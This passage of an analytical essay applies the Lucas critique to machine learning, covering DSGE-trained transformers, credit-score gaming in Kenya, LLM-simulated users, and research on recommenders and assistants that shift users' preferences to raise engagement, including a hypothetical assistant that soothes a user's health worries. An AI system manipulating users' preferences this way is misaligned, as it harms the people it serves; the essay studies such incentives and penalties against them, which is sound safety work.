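In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas asked whether a neural network could learn from data alone what economists build into structural models. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on data from a New Keynesian model, a small DSGE model in which prices adjust slowly. They then had it forecast the output gap, inflation and the interest rate for 50 periods under parameters that were not used in training. The forecasts nearly matched the true values but slightly understated the most extreme peaks and drops. A linear model that used only past values, like those Lucas criticised, had about ten times the squared error.

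The network was worse at tracing the effects of a single shock, such as a surprise change in the interest rate. It generally got the initial direction and rough size right, but its forecasts then oscillated too much and sometimes changed sign. A central bank that trusted them might conclude that a rate rise would lower inflation for a while and then push it up.

Gupta and Imas later added a correction because the network had received the economy's parameters and shocks as inputs, which made the comparison with the linear model unfair. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, whymacro points out that a DSGE model's output is a function of its parameters and shocks, so the network only had to learn that function. In Lucas's notation, the network received λ, the government's rule, after training on other simulated economies in which behaviour varied with λ. Economists studying a real country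 have only one history and don't know the true parameters.

In a second experiment, Gupta and Imas gave a transformer only the economy's outputs. It still had a much lower error than a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that aren't observed directly. whymacro also finds this unsurprising, because the filter had only one history to learn from. The blog also reports that when Apoorva Lal tested the original network on parameters further outside its training range, its forecasts and responses to shocks got worse.

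### When the simulator is also the answer key

In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) tested several kinds of network on DSGE-Gym, a benchmark of eight simulated economies. The smallest economies have 11 variables, and the largest is a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank. Each network predicted an economy's next state from its current state and the next period's shocks. Networks trained on ordinary times under the old policy predicted ordinary times well. When shocks were five times their usual size, the error rose to as much as 40 times its ordinary level, and the most flexible networks usually did worst.

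Xu then trained the same networks on data the simulator had generated under a range of policies and shock sizes, without increasing the amount of data. The table shows a transformer's error after a policy change, relative to how much the variables normally vary.

| New policy | Trained under the old policy only | Trained on a range of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
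| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, in the 230-variable model | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The wider training data helped a great deal in the first four cases, where the new policy moves the economy somewhere it has not been. For example, a more generous benefit raises the normal level of unemployment, and the old data contain few observations near that new level. By contrast, a central bank that responds more strongly to inflation keeps the economy in a region the old data already cover well. Across all the networks Xu tried, errors in the first four cases fell by factors of between 10 and about 280, except for one that fell by a factor of about 670.

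The benchmark's design favours the structural model, because the simulator that generates the training data also supplies the right answers. The test policies also lay within the range covered by the wider training data, so the networks did not have to extrapolate. Xu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of economic structure from that of more varied data, which a cruder simulator might also provide.

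Another of Xu's results suggests that a slightly wrong simulator can predict poorly. Economists often simplify a DSGE model by treating all its responses as straight lines. Under large shocks, the true model simplified this way had about twice the error of a basic network trained only on ordinary times, even though all its deep parameters were correct.

A video service would face the same danger if it used the two equations for the bored viewer to generate viewing records for every quality from 0 to 2, then trained a network on them. If real viewers cancel their subscriptions when quality falls below 0.4, the network will still forecast a small, steady watch time at 0.3, because the equations don't include cancellation. More simulated records would only make the network reproduce that mistake more exactly.

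Chib and Tan (2025) tested this kind of training on real data in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*. They generated millions of artificial histories from a DSGE model, mixed them with actual data and trained a transformer to forecast the economy through 2025. whymacro reports that 90% of the training data was simulated. The transformer predicted the persistence of near-zero interest rates well, but it forecast extreme deflation during the largest surge in inflation since the 1980s. These were also forecasts of the economy's actual course, which are easier to check than forecasts of what a different policy would have done.

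### How people game a rule

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a structural model on real people. In Kenya, many lending apps calculate a credit score from how applicants use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. The paper calls this manipulation, but "gaming" is clearer because the users are changing their behaviour to influence the system.

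In their model, each person has a natural level of every habit, such as the number of texts they send in a week. Changing a habit takes money or effort, and this cost grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays β cents for each extra text, the person picks the change that maximises

- β × change − ½ × c × change²

The best choice is a change of β/c, where c is the model's deep parameter and measures how hard the habit is to change.

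To estimate c for each habit, Björkegren and colleagues built an app similar to the lenders' and recruited more than 1,500 people in Nairobi. In some weeks the app paid people the same whatever they did. In others it offered a randomly chosen payment for one habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. By these figures, paying one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per call should produce only two extra calls.

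Gaming makes a lender's predictions less accurate because some people can change their habits more easily than others. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and the lender can't tell whether a person who sends many texts does so naturally or is good at gaming. If everyone responded to a payment equally, the lender could subtract the same number of texts from each person's total and lose no accuracy.

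In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The app used one of two rules. Researchers fitted the standard rule to people's natural habits. For the robust rule, they calculated how people would respond to different weights and chose the weights accordingly. High earners in the sample sent fewer texts and made more calls, so the standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents per text sent and paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, since people can easily change how many texts they send, and paid 0.542 cents per call. Some participants saw the rule and an earnings calculator, and others learned only which characteristic the app would predict.

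The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments, in dollars, across all the characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction if nobody games the rule | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Model's prediction if people know the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. If a lender had switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula, its error would have risen by only 9.3%, close to the 9.8% the model predicts from the first stage of the experiment. The forecast was not entirely blind, because the researchers set one part of the model, the spread in gaming ability, by rule of thumb and checked it against results after several weeks.

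The model greatly overestimated how much disclosure would hurt the standard rule. It predicted that the error would rise by about $4.12, but it rose by $0.86. In their 2026 online appendix, the researchers conclude that the model is good at ranking rules, and that the robust method works by avoiding rules that people could easily game. A lender could therefore use the model with some confidence to choose between two formulas, but would get a very inaccurate estimate of how much money a bad formula would lose.

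Phone habits explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so both rules predicted income poorly even before anyone gamed them. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could have been due to chance. Each challenge also lasted only a week, though the 2020 version of the paper describes how the researchers tried to mimic longer experience by discussing with participants how to change each habit.

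Björkegren and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate a lender that keeps refitting a standard rule to the latest data. After about four rounds, the refitted rule was nearly as accurate as the robust rule, but then it got worse. When the target was intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any refitting. In the terms of performative prediction, refitting is a search for a stable rule, whereas the robust method is a direct search for an optimal one, using a model of how people respond.

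### What people want and what they do

The Kenyan study only had to predict habits, and its researchers could ask people their income. A recommender's designers usually want to know what users prefer, but they have records only of what users do. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan call this an inversion problem, because designers have to work backwards from behaviour to the state of mind that produced it. People sometimes click without thinking, so a model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about preferences.

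That mistake can also make predictions about a new policy wrong. Suppose two people each watch a video service for 60 minutes a night while autoplay is on. The first wants to watch for 50 minutes and stays another 10 because the next video starts by itself. The second wants to watch for 10 minutes and stays another 50 for the same reason. Their viewing records are identical, so we couldn't distinguish them by collecting more of the same data. If the service turns autoplay off, the first will watch for 50 minutes and the second for 10.

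Structural methods usually get round this by assuming that people optimise some objective or that the whole system is in equilibrium, as *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) explains. Such a method would infer that the second viewer wants 60 minutes of video a night and predict that they will keep pressing play.

The service could separate the two viewers by turning autoplay off for a random sample of users. It still couldn't be sure that the second viewer wants exactly 10 minutes, because that figure is also a record of behavior. Asking people what they want would help, though they may not know either. Preferences can also change, and Carroll and colleagues have tried to use past interactions to learn how users' preferences change.

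### Language models as simulated users

Instead of running an experiment, a company could ask people to guess how users will react. Björkegren and colleagues tried this by asking 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, how much a typical Kenyan would change various phone habits for a given payment. The costs of changing habits implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in an experiment. Judging by the appendix, respondents treated an extra call as about 1.4 times as costly as an extra text, while the measured ratio was about 14. In simulations where people knew the formula, a rule for predicting income based on these guesses still did much better than the standard rule, but a rule for predicting intelligence did about the same as the standard one.

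A language model asked to play a user makes the same kind of guess, but is trained on far more text about people. kawine argues in *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* that this could get round the Lucas critique. Early in 2020, a model given the news could in principle have reasoned from reports of a new virus to lockdowns, government stimulus and inflation, although nothing in the recent price data suggested this would happen. Such a model could similarly predict from a description of a new policy how people would change their behaviour.

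kawine makes the argument without testing it, and a test on past events would be hard to interpret. A model trained on text from after 2020 has already read about the inflation, so it may remember the answer instead of predicting it.

Researchers can avoid this by inventing situations that nobody has written about. Benjamin Manning and John Horton did so in *General Social Agents* (2025) with more than 800,000 new games. They gave language models instructions based on theories of behaviour and adjusted the instructions to fit how people had played a few related games. In a sample of 1,500 of the new games, the models predicted people's initial play better, on average, than game-theory equilibria did. This is good evidence that language models can predict some first reactions to unfamiliar rules. But a forecast of first reactions would have missed the slow fall in clicks on Google's low-quality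 advertisements.

Language models have done worse at imitating particular people. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and others gave models detailed information about real individuals and compared these "digital twins" with the people in 19 studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less.

This lack of variation matters even to a company that cares only about its users as a group. Gaming hurt the Kenyan rules because some people were better at it than others. If simulated users had all responded alike, the standard rule would have looked safer than it was. A test on simulated users who were all close to average would also have missed the harmful advice that the assistant in Williams and colleagues' study gave to only 2% of users.

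*Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 study by Preethi Seshadri and others, compared real and simulated customers of AI shopping assistants. The assistants' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. The simulations also understated the assistants' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

None of these three studies switched people from a familiar policy to a new one, so they are only indirect evidence about how well language models would predict the effects of a new feed. A developer who trains and tests an assistant on the same simulated users also has the problem of Xu's benchmark, where the simulator supplies both the training data and the test answers.

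### Trying several policies on real people

A platform can also assign different policies to users at random. If a search engine shows some people two advertisements, others four and others six, it can make a reasonable guess about how people would respond to five without knowing why anyone clicks. It would know much less about how they would respond to twenty, which might drive them to another search engine.

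Combinations of changes are harder to predict. A platform with ten settings, each on or off, has 1,024 possible policies. If the effects add up, the platform can predict the result of every policy after testing each setting once. If every pair of settings can also interact, it has another 45 effects to measure. Changes that look good separately can do harm together, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

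Björkegren and colleagues found signs of such side effects too. When they paid people for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call. But the researchers could measure few of these effects precisely, so they set all of them to zero in their model.

A structural model can reduce the number of experiments a platform needs. The researchers in Kenya paid people for one habit at a time, then used the model to predict how they would respond to formulas that combined several habits, much as McKay and Wolf combine measured responses to interest-rate shocks. The experiments also let them check the model. If the burden of changing a habit grows with the square of the change, as the model assumes, doubling a payment should double the response. This was roughly true, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards.

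Like the feed experiments, the Kenyan study and its model leave out what happens when everyone faces the new rule at once. A participant who wanted more incoming calls had to persuade friends who mostly had no reason to help. If a lender rewarded incoming calls across the whole country, friends could agree to call each other. Incoming calls would be much easier to fake, so the policy would have changed c, the model's deep parameter. A platform could look for such effects by switching whole towns or groups of friends to the new system together, though the results would be less precise because there would be fewer groups to compare.

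A company can check any of these methods by fitting a model to all but one of the changes it has already tested, predicting the effect of the one it left out, and comparing the prediction with what happened. Xu proposes a similar test for simulated economies, withholding one set of policies from training, but has not yet run it. The changes the company leaves out should include its most unusual ones, since a model that can only predict the effects of small adjustments will be of little use for a new system.

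## Does an accurate model of users remove the incentive to manipulate them?

Suppose a service fills people's feeds with items about two topics, A and B, and wants as many clicks as possible. A share x of the items is about A. The more people see of A, the more it interests them, and once their interest has settled (the numbers are invented),

- interest in A = 0.1 + 0.5x
- click rate on A = half of the interest in A
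- click rate on B = 0.15

Multiplying each click rate by the topic's share of the feed gives

- clicks per item = x(0.05 + 0.25x) + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.15 − 0.10x + 0.25x²

In the past x has been 0.2, so interest in A is 0.2, and people click on 10% of the items about A and 15% of those about B. An analyst who knows only these reduced-form click rates will tell the service to drop A. Clicks then rise from 0.14 per item to 0.15, as the analyst predicted. An analyst who knows the true equations will tell the service to show only A. Interest in A then rises to 0.6, and clicks rise to 0.30 per item.

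The second analyst is clearly better by Lucas's standard. The reduced-form rates imply that a feed of A alone would get 0.10 clicks per item, a third of the true figure. But the service triples people's interest in A only because the second analyst's forecast shows that doing so will bring more clicks. The first analyst's advice also changes people, lowering their interest in A from 0.2 to 0.1, but the service gains nothing from that change. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to raise interest in A was already present, and the true equations allow the service to pursue it.

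The equations don't determine whether this is manipulation, just as they didn't for Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise. Few people would object if A were chess and they were glad to have discovered it, but many would object if A were gossip they wished they had never started reading.

An accurate model can also lead to less influence. Suppose people tire of A, so that interest settles at 0.7 − 0.5x. At x = 0.2 they click on 30% of the items about A, and the first analyst would recommend showing only A. That would lower interest from 0.6 to 0.2 and clicks to 0.10 per item. The second analyst would raise x only to 0.4, where interest is 0.5 and clicks peak at 0.19 per item. The correct model protects people from a feed they would tire of, because the service loses clicks when people lose interest.

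The incentive to manipulate users also depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. In the original example, interest in A takes time to grow. A system that had the true equations but maximized only immediate clicks would compare today's click rates, 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, and choose B. The service will try to increase people's interest in A only if it has an accurate model and its objective also counts later clicks.

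### A government that knows the right model

Economists studied a similar problem soon after Lucas published his critique. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that has an agreed aim and knows the size and timing of its policies' effects. They showed that such a government can still do worse by choosing the best action in each period than by following a fixed rule.

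One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody lived. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. A government that could credibly refuse to build any dams would end up with no houses to protect.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a simple version for inflation. Inflation is costly, but surprise inflation has benefits, such as lower unemployment or a fall in the real value of the government's debt. With one of their parameters set to 1,

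- loss = ½ × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Let b, the benefit from each point of surprise inflation, be 4. The table shows the government's loss for two rates of actual inflation and two rates of expected inflation, with negative values representing gains.

| Government chooses | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 16 |
| 4% | −8 | 8 |

Whatever inflation rate people expect, the government does best by choosing 4%, because the benefit of a little more inflation exceeds the cost until inflation reaches b, which is 4% here. People can work this out, so they expect 4%, and inflation doesn't surprise them. The government ends up with 4% inflation and a loss of 8. If it could bind itself to 0%, people would expect 0% and the loss would be 0.

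The problem in this example arises even though nobody is mistaken about anything. Kydland and Prescott point out that the government also takes account of everything its decision will do to the future. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two economists won the Nobel prize, stresses that the problem arises even when the government wants only what is best for its citizens.

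Sargent's government, which kept refitting the wrong Phillips curve, settled at 5% inflation and a loss of 50. A government with the right curve would also end up there if it couldn't commit. When people expect 5%, a cut to zero raises unemployment to 10%, and the loss is 10² = 100. The government could work out from the correct model that its loss would be only 25 if people expected zero inflation, but knowing this wouldn't enable it to make them expect zero.

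Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that adjusts an investment tax credit to steady the economy. In each round, the government estimates how firms invest, chooses the best policy for that behaviour, and re-estimates once firms have adapted. In one case, the first two rounds helped, but the policy then got worse and ended up clearly worse than never varying the credit. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round. The government had ignored its rule's effect on firms' behaviour, the mistake Lucas warned about. But Kydland and Prescott add that accounting for this effect would not fix the problem with choosing the best action period by period.

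Kydland and Prescott proposed keeping the economic model but using it to compare whole rules. The government would then adopt a rule that performs well and make it hard to change. They preferred simple rules, so that the public could easily tell when a government had departed from one, and suggested that new rules passed by Congress might take effect only after two years. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, their work shifted attention from individual policy decisions to the design of institutions, and the central bank reforms of the 1990s have their roots in it. The Academy calls those reforms "arguably" an important factor in the low inflation that followed. Other things changed in those years too, so the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

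A government's reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one period. If it has promised zero inflation, cheating gains it 8 now and costs it 8 next period. Since it cares less about next period than about this one, it would cheat, and nobody believes the promise. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

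- inflation = 4 × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

where q is the weight it gives to next period's loss. With q at 0.5, it can promise 1.33% and its loss is about 0.9. With q at 0.9, it can promise about 0.2%.

Reputation would restrain a recommender less than it restrains a government, because it works only if people notice broken promises. Governments publish inflation figures, but no agency measures how much a feed has changed its users' interests. The service also has less reason than the government to want a binding rule. The public foresees the government's inflation, so the government gains nothing from it on average and would welcome such a rule. The service's users don't foresee that they will become more interested in A, and the service collects 0.30 clicks per item instead of 0.15. Somebody else would have to impose the rule, or users would have to be ready to leave.

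### Penalising changes in preferences

If knowing how users respond doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate them, a designer can use that knowledge to change what the system is rewarded for. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and the user gets more out of items that point in a similar direction. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one, usually close to their preferences. Following a theory from economics, users then drift towards preferences that the items they expect to see will easily satisfy, but they also care about what they like now. Users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by leading them there.

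A real company can't observe its users' preferences or how they change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on records of what the recommender had offered and what users had picked. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed rule for how people choose converts this estimate into a prediction of the next pick. Training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the actual picks. To predict picks well, the network has to learn how preferences change.

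The researchers can then test a recommender that nobody has deployed. They give the network the new recommender's first offer, draw a pick from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. The network was trained on 10,000 histories of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of recommenders. It learned to estimate preferences almost as accurately as a method given the true law, and it came close to predicting how preferences would drift under a recommender that offered items at random. The network is in effect a structural model of taste, learned from data instead of written down by an economist.

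Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users picked in three ways:

- by the user's preferences at the time, which is ordinary engagement
- by the preferences the user started with
- by the preferences the user would have developed with the random recommender, which the researchers call natural preference shifts

The last two sets of preferences serve as "safe" reference points. A recommender that leads people far from both will do well on the first score and badly on the other two. An ordinary recommender maximises only the first score, while the penalised one maximises the sum of all three, which is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving users away from the safe preferences. The table shows results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

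| Items judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon reinforcement learning raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 by driving users into one small region of the circle, where they picked items that their original selves would on balance have slightly disliked. The total fell from 9.69 to 6.33. With the penalty, the long-horizon system's engagement was about 30% lower than without it, but its total rose to 16.05. The penalised myopic system also improved, though Carroll and colleagues consider its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because the system looks only one step ahead.

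As expected, the penalised system has the highest total, because it was trained to maximise that total. Weighting the scores equally is also a choice, but the comparison between the two long-horizon systems doesn't depend much on it. The ordinary system would have the higher total of the two only if engagement counted more than about five times as much as each of the other scores.

These systems could train by interacting directly with users. A company would rather not test an unfinished recommender on its customers, so Carroll and colleagues also trained both kinds of long-horizon system inside the simulator they had learned from the records. They then evaluated each system twice, once with the users' true preferences and once with the learned model's estimates.

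| Long-horizon system | Current | Initial | Natural | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on users, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on users, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in simulator, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in simulator, penalised | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The last two systems learned from the same model of how preferences change, and their results differed only because their objectives did. One used the model to lead users away from what they had wanted and had a true total of 3.36, while the other used it to stay close to what they had wanted and had a true total of 15.52.

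The table also shows that a designer can't assume a cruder model of people will make a system less harmful, even though the better model brought more influence in the two-topic example. The learned simulator was an imperfect substitute for the users themselves, and the unpenalised system that trained in it got less engagement but also scored lower on users' initial and natural preferences.

The learned model correctly ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, though it put the two penalised systems in the wrong order. It also overestimated the scores of the harmful systems. Its estimated total for the unpenalised system trained in the simulator was 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and its estimated score by natural preferences was 1.48, when the true score was negative. Its estimate for the penalised system trained in the simulator was off by only 0.37. A company that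 approved any recommender with an estimated total above 7 would have approved the worst one in the table.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a favourable setting, one in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences. Real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The method also needs a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and nobody knows that rule for real people. When they gave the network a somewhat wrong rule, it estimated preferences nearly as well but predicted users' choices less accurately. The less accurate predictions are helpful because a company can observe choices and so could notice that its rule was wrong.

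Both reference points have problems. A random recommender also influences people, and a penalty for leaving the safe region applies even to harmless changes in taste, such as a listener coming to love jazz. Initial preferences are hard to find in real data because users have often spent years with earlier recommenders before the records begin. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to infer earlier preferences from later choices, but it can't recover what people wanted before the records began.

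### When preferences are no longer deep parameters

Lucas's remedy treats preferences as deep parameters. In a model of a household, an economist can use fixed preferences both to predict how the household will respond to a new tax and to judge whether the tax leaves it better off. Because the household's preferences are the same before and after the tax, the economist can judge both situations by the same standard.

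In the two-topic example, people's interest in A is 0.2 under the old policy, 0.1 if the service drops A and 0.6 if it shows only A, so interest is not a deep parameter. An analyst can instead treat the law of preference change as the deep parameter. The 0.1 and 0.5 in the first equation stay the same under all three policies, so the analyst can use them to predict clicks correctly again.

This works only if the analyst can learn the law and the law doesn't change. The analyst can't learn the 0.5 from records at x = 0.2 alone. If interest settled at 0.18 + 0.1x, those records would be the same, but a feed of A alone would get only 0.14 clicks per item and the service should drop A. The analyst needs data from other values of x. And if people learn how the feed is affecting them and start to resist it, the 0.5 will fall, much as firms' price-setting changed when inflation rose.

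Even a perfect law of preference change doesn't replace the second use of fixed preferences. The table below compares a feed of only B with a feed of only A, as judged by three versions of the same people. It assumes that click rates measure how much people value what they see, an assumption that favors the service.

| Judged by people whose interest in A is | Only B | Only A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as under the old policy | 0.15 | 0.10 |
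| 0.1, as after a feed of only B | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.6, as after a feed of only A | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The service could run either feed, survey its users a year later and find that they prefer it to the alternative. Either survey would reflect users' real preferences at that point, and the model would have predicted both results. Users' old preferences favour B, but they are partly the result of an earlier decision to set x at 0.2, so it isn't obvious that they should decide the choice.

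In their later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by all the standards a person could come to have. They note that adding the person's preferences to the model's description of the world lets the model track how those preferences change but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

If people clicked on 35% of the items about B, all three rows of the table would favour B, and the service could choose it without deciding whose standards matter. A company can use an accurate model of preference change to find out whether it has to make that decision.

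Carroll and colleagues give an example of how the ambiguity could arise with an assistant. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If her assistant was trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content, though her earlier self would have been horrified, and the assistant could have predicted both reactions perfectly.

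Economists had met a milder form of this problem. Kydland and Prescott discuss Pollak's 1968 solution for plans carried out by successive generations with different preferences. Each generation does what is best by its own preferences, given what the later ones will do. This solution is a reasonable prediction of their behavior, but it doesn't determine whose preferences a planner should serve. The generations also didn't have a planner who could choose their preferences.

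The penalties in the 2022 experiment give equal weight to current, initial and natural preferences. Designers could choose other standards, and each would give the system different incentives. The law of preference change doesn't determine which standard they should choose.

### Keeping the system ignorant

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by keeping the system from learning how it affects people. The reduced-form analyst, for example, never tried to make anyone more interested in A. The Pinterest recommender was similarly protected, intentionally or not, because it trained on simulated users whose general interests were fixed.

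This protection is weaker if the system can learn by trial and error. In the two-topic example, the old share of 0.2 produces the fewest clicks of any share. Moving x to 0.1 or to 0.3 raises clicks from 0.14 to 0.1425, provided each trial lasts long enough for interest to settle. A system that keeps moving in the direction that helped will end up showing only B or only A, depending on which way it moved first. If it ends at A, it will have tripled people's interest in A without using any equation for interest.

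Two theoretical results bear on whether a capable system could stay ignorant. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions even after the source of its data changes in a wide variety of ways must have learned an approximate causal model of that source, however it was trained. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

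The idea behind the proof can be illustrated with a weather forecaster who scores a point for correctly saying whether it will rain. Suppose we force rain with probability p, otherwise leave the weather alone, and tell the forecaster p. If the natural chance of rain is r, the best forecast is "rain" whenever p + (1 − p)r exceeds one half. A forecaster who always makes the best forecast and switches to "rain" at p = 0.375 must be acting on an r of 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. We can therefore infer what the forecaster has learned about the weather from the switching point. Richens and Everitt apply the same method to whole networks of causes, including causes that the agent never observes directly.

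However, the theorem covers only tasks like forecasting rain, where the agent's decision has no effect on its environment. A recommender's choices do affect its users, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. They also caution that an agent may need a causal model but be unable to learn one. If its training data don't contain enough information to distinguish cause from effect, it will fail to adapt.

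Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the world. Their agent receives a goal made up of steps to complete in order, and it can pursue many such goals. Let n be the largest number of steps it can handle, and δ (delta) its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.5 means it succeeds at least half as often. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, then an observer can recover an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

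- √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An observer can estimate the probability of a result by setting an agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and enough choices narrow down the probability. If the true probability is 0.5, the observer can estimate it to within 0.1 using a perfect agent that can handle 51 steps, or to within 0.05 using one that can handle 201. With an agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, 51 steps are still enough to get within about 0.14.

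The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the perfect agent with 51 steps could be off by 0.02, so it might treat the event as impossible. But the method can be more accurate than the guarantee implies. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the error, but the observer recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

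Applied to people, the theorem implies that an agent able to achieve many different long-term goals by acting on its users must have learned how they respond. Its policy would contain this information even if it had no explicit model of users. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

Users also violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, but nobody observes a user's preferences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, which removes that objection in principle. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. A user who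 leaves for good, or who can't unlearn what a feed has taught them, violates the first condition.

Narrow systems can work with less knowledge than general ones. A recommender that pursues only clicks doesn't have to achieve many different goals, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must learn much about people. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step, we can't recover anything about the world's probabilities from its choices, so it can do its job without a world model. This supports the case for myopia as a safeguard, though a myopic recommender can still change people as a side effect or become a planner through repeated retraining.

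Keeping a system ignorant of how its actions change users is more realistic for a song recommender than for an assistant that people trust with long and varied tasks. An assistant that plans a patient's rehabilitation or teaches someone a language has to predict how its actions will change that person, because changing them is the point of the task.

Not knowing how users will respond also makes it harder to keep a system safe. Richens and colleagues observe that many safety proposals need an accurate model of how people and the world will respond, and hope that developers can extract such models from capable agents. For example, Carroll and colleagues tested penalties for recommenders that shift users away from their initial or natural preferences. To calculate such a penalty, a company first has to predict how the recommender will change those preferences. A company that knew as little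 about this as the reduced-form analyst could not do so.

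## Which objectives reduce the incentive, and what do they cost?

A penalty on preference change counteracts the incentive to change people but doesn't remove it from the score. If the penalty is too small, the system can still raise its score by changing people. Some researchers have therefore looked for scores that a system can't raise this way.

### Routes to a higher score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse scores with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decision, its score and whatever else matters. An arrow normally means one thing directly affects another, but an arrow into the decision means the system has that information when it decides.

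One of their examples is a service that chooses posts for a user and whose score is the number of clicks. The diagram has two routes from its decision to its score:

- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's opinions → clicks

The service can use the direct route by finding posts the user already likes, or the route through opinions by changing what the user likes. For instance, an emotional person's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the score.

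A system has an instrumental control incentive on something if controlling it is a means to a higher score. To test for one, we take the system's best decision but give the user's opinions the value they would have had under some other decision. If the expected score changes, the incentive exists. (If several policies are equally good, the score has to change for all of them.)

In the two-topic example, interest in A settles at 0.1 + 0.5x when A makes up a share x of the feed. An all-A feed gets the most clicks, at 0.30 per item. If people saw that feed but kept their old interest of 0.2, it would get 0.10. The service therefore has an instrumental control incentive on people's interest.

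Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score. Checking for such a path requires no numbers, so an engineer can do it from the diagram alone, but the check can't distinguish a strong incentive from a negligible one.

One remedy is to score the service on predicted clicks. A separate model predicts what the user would have clicked on if they still held their original opinions, and the service maximises those clicks. Its posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the score.

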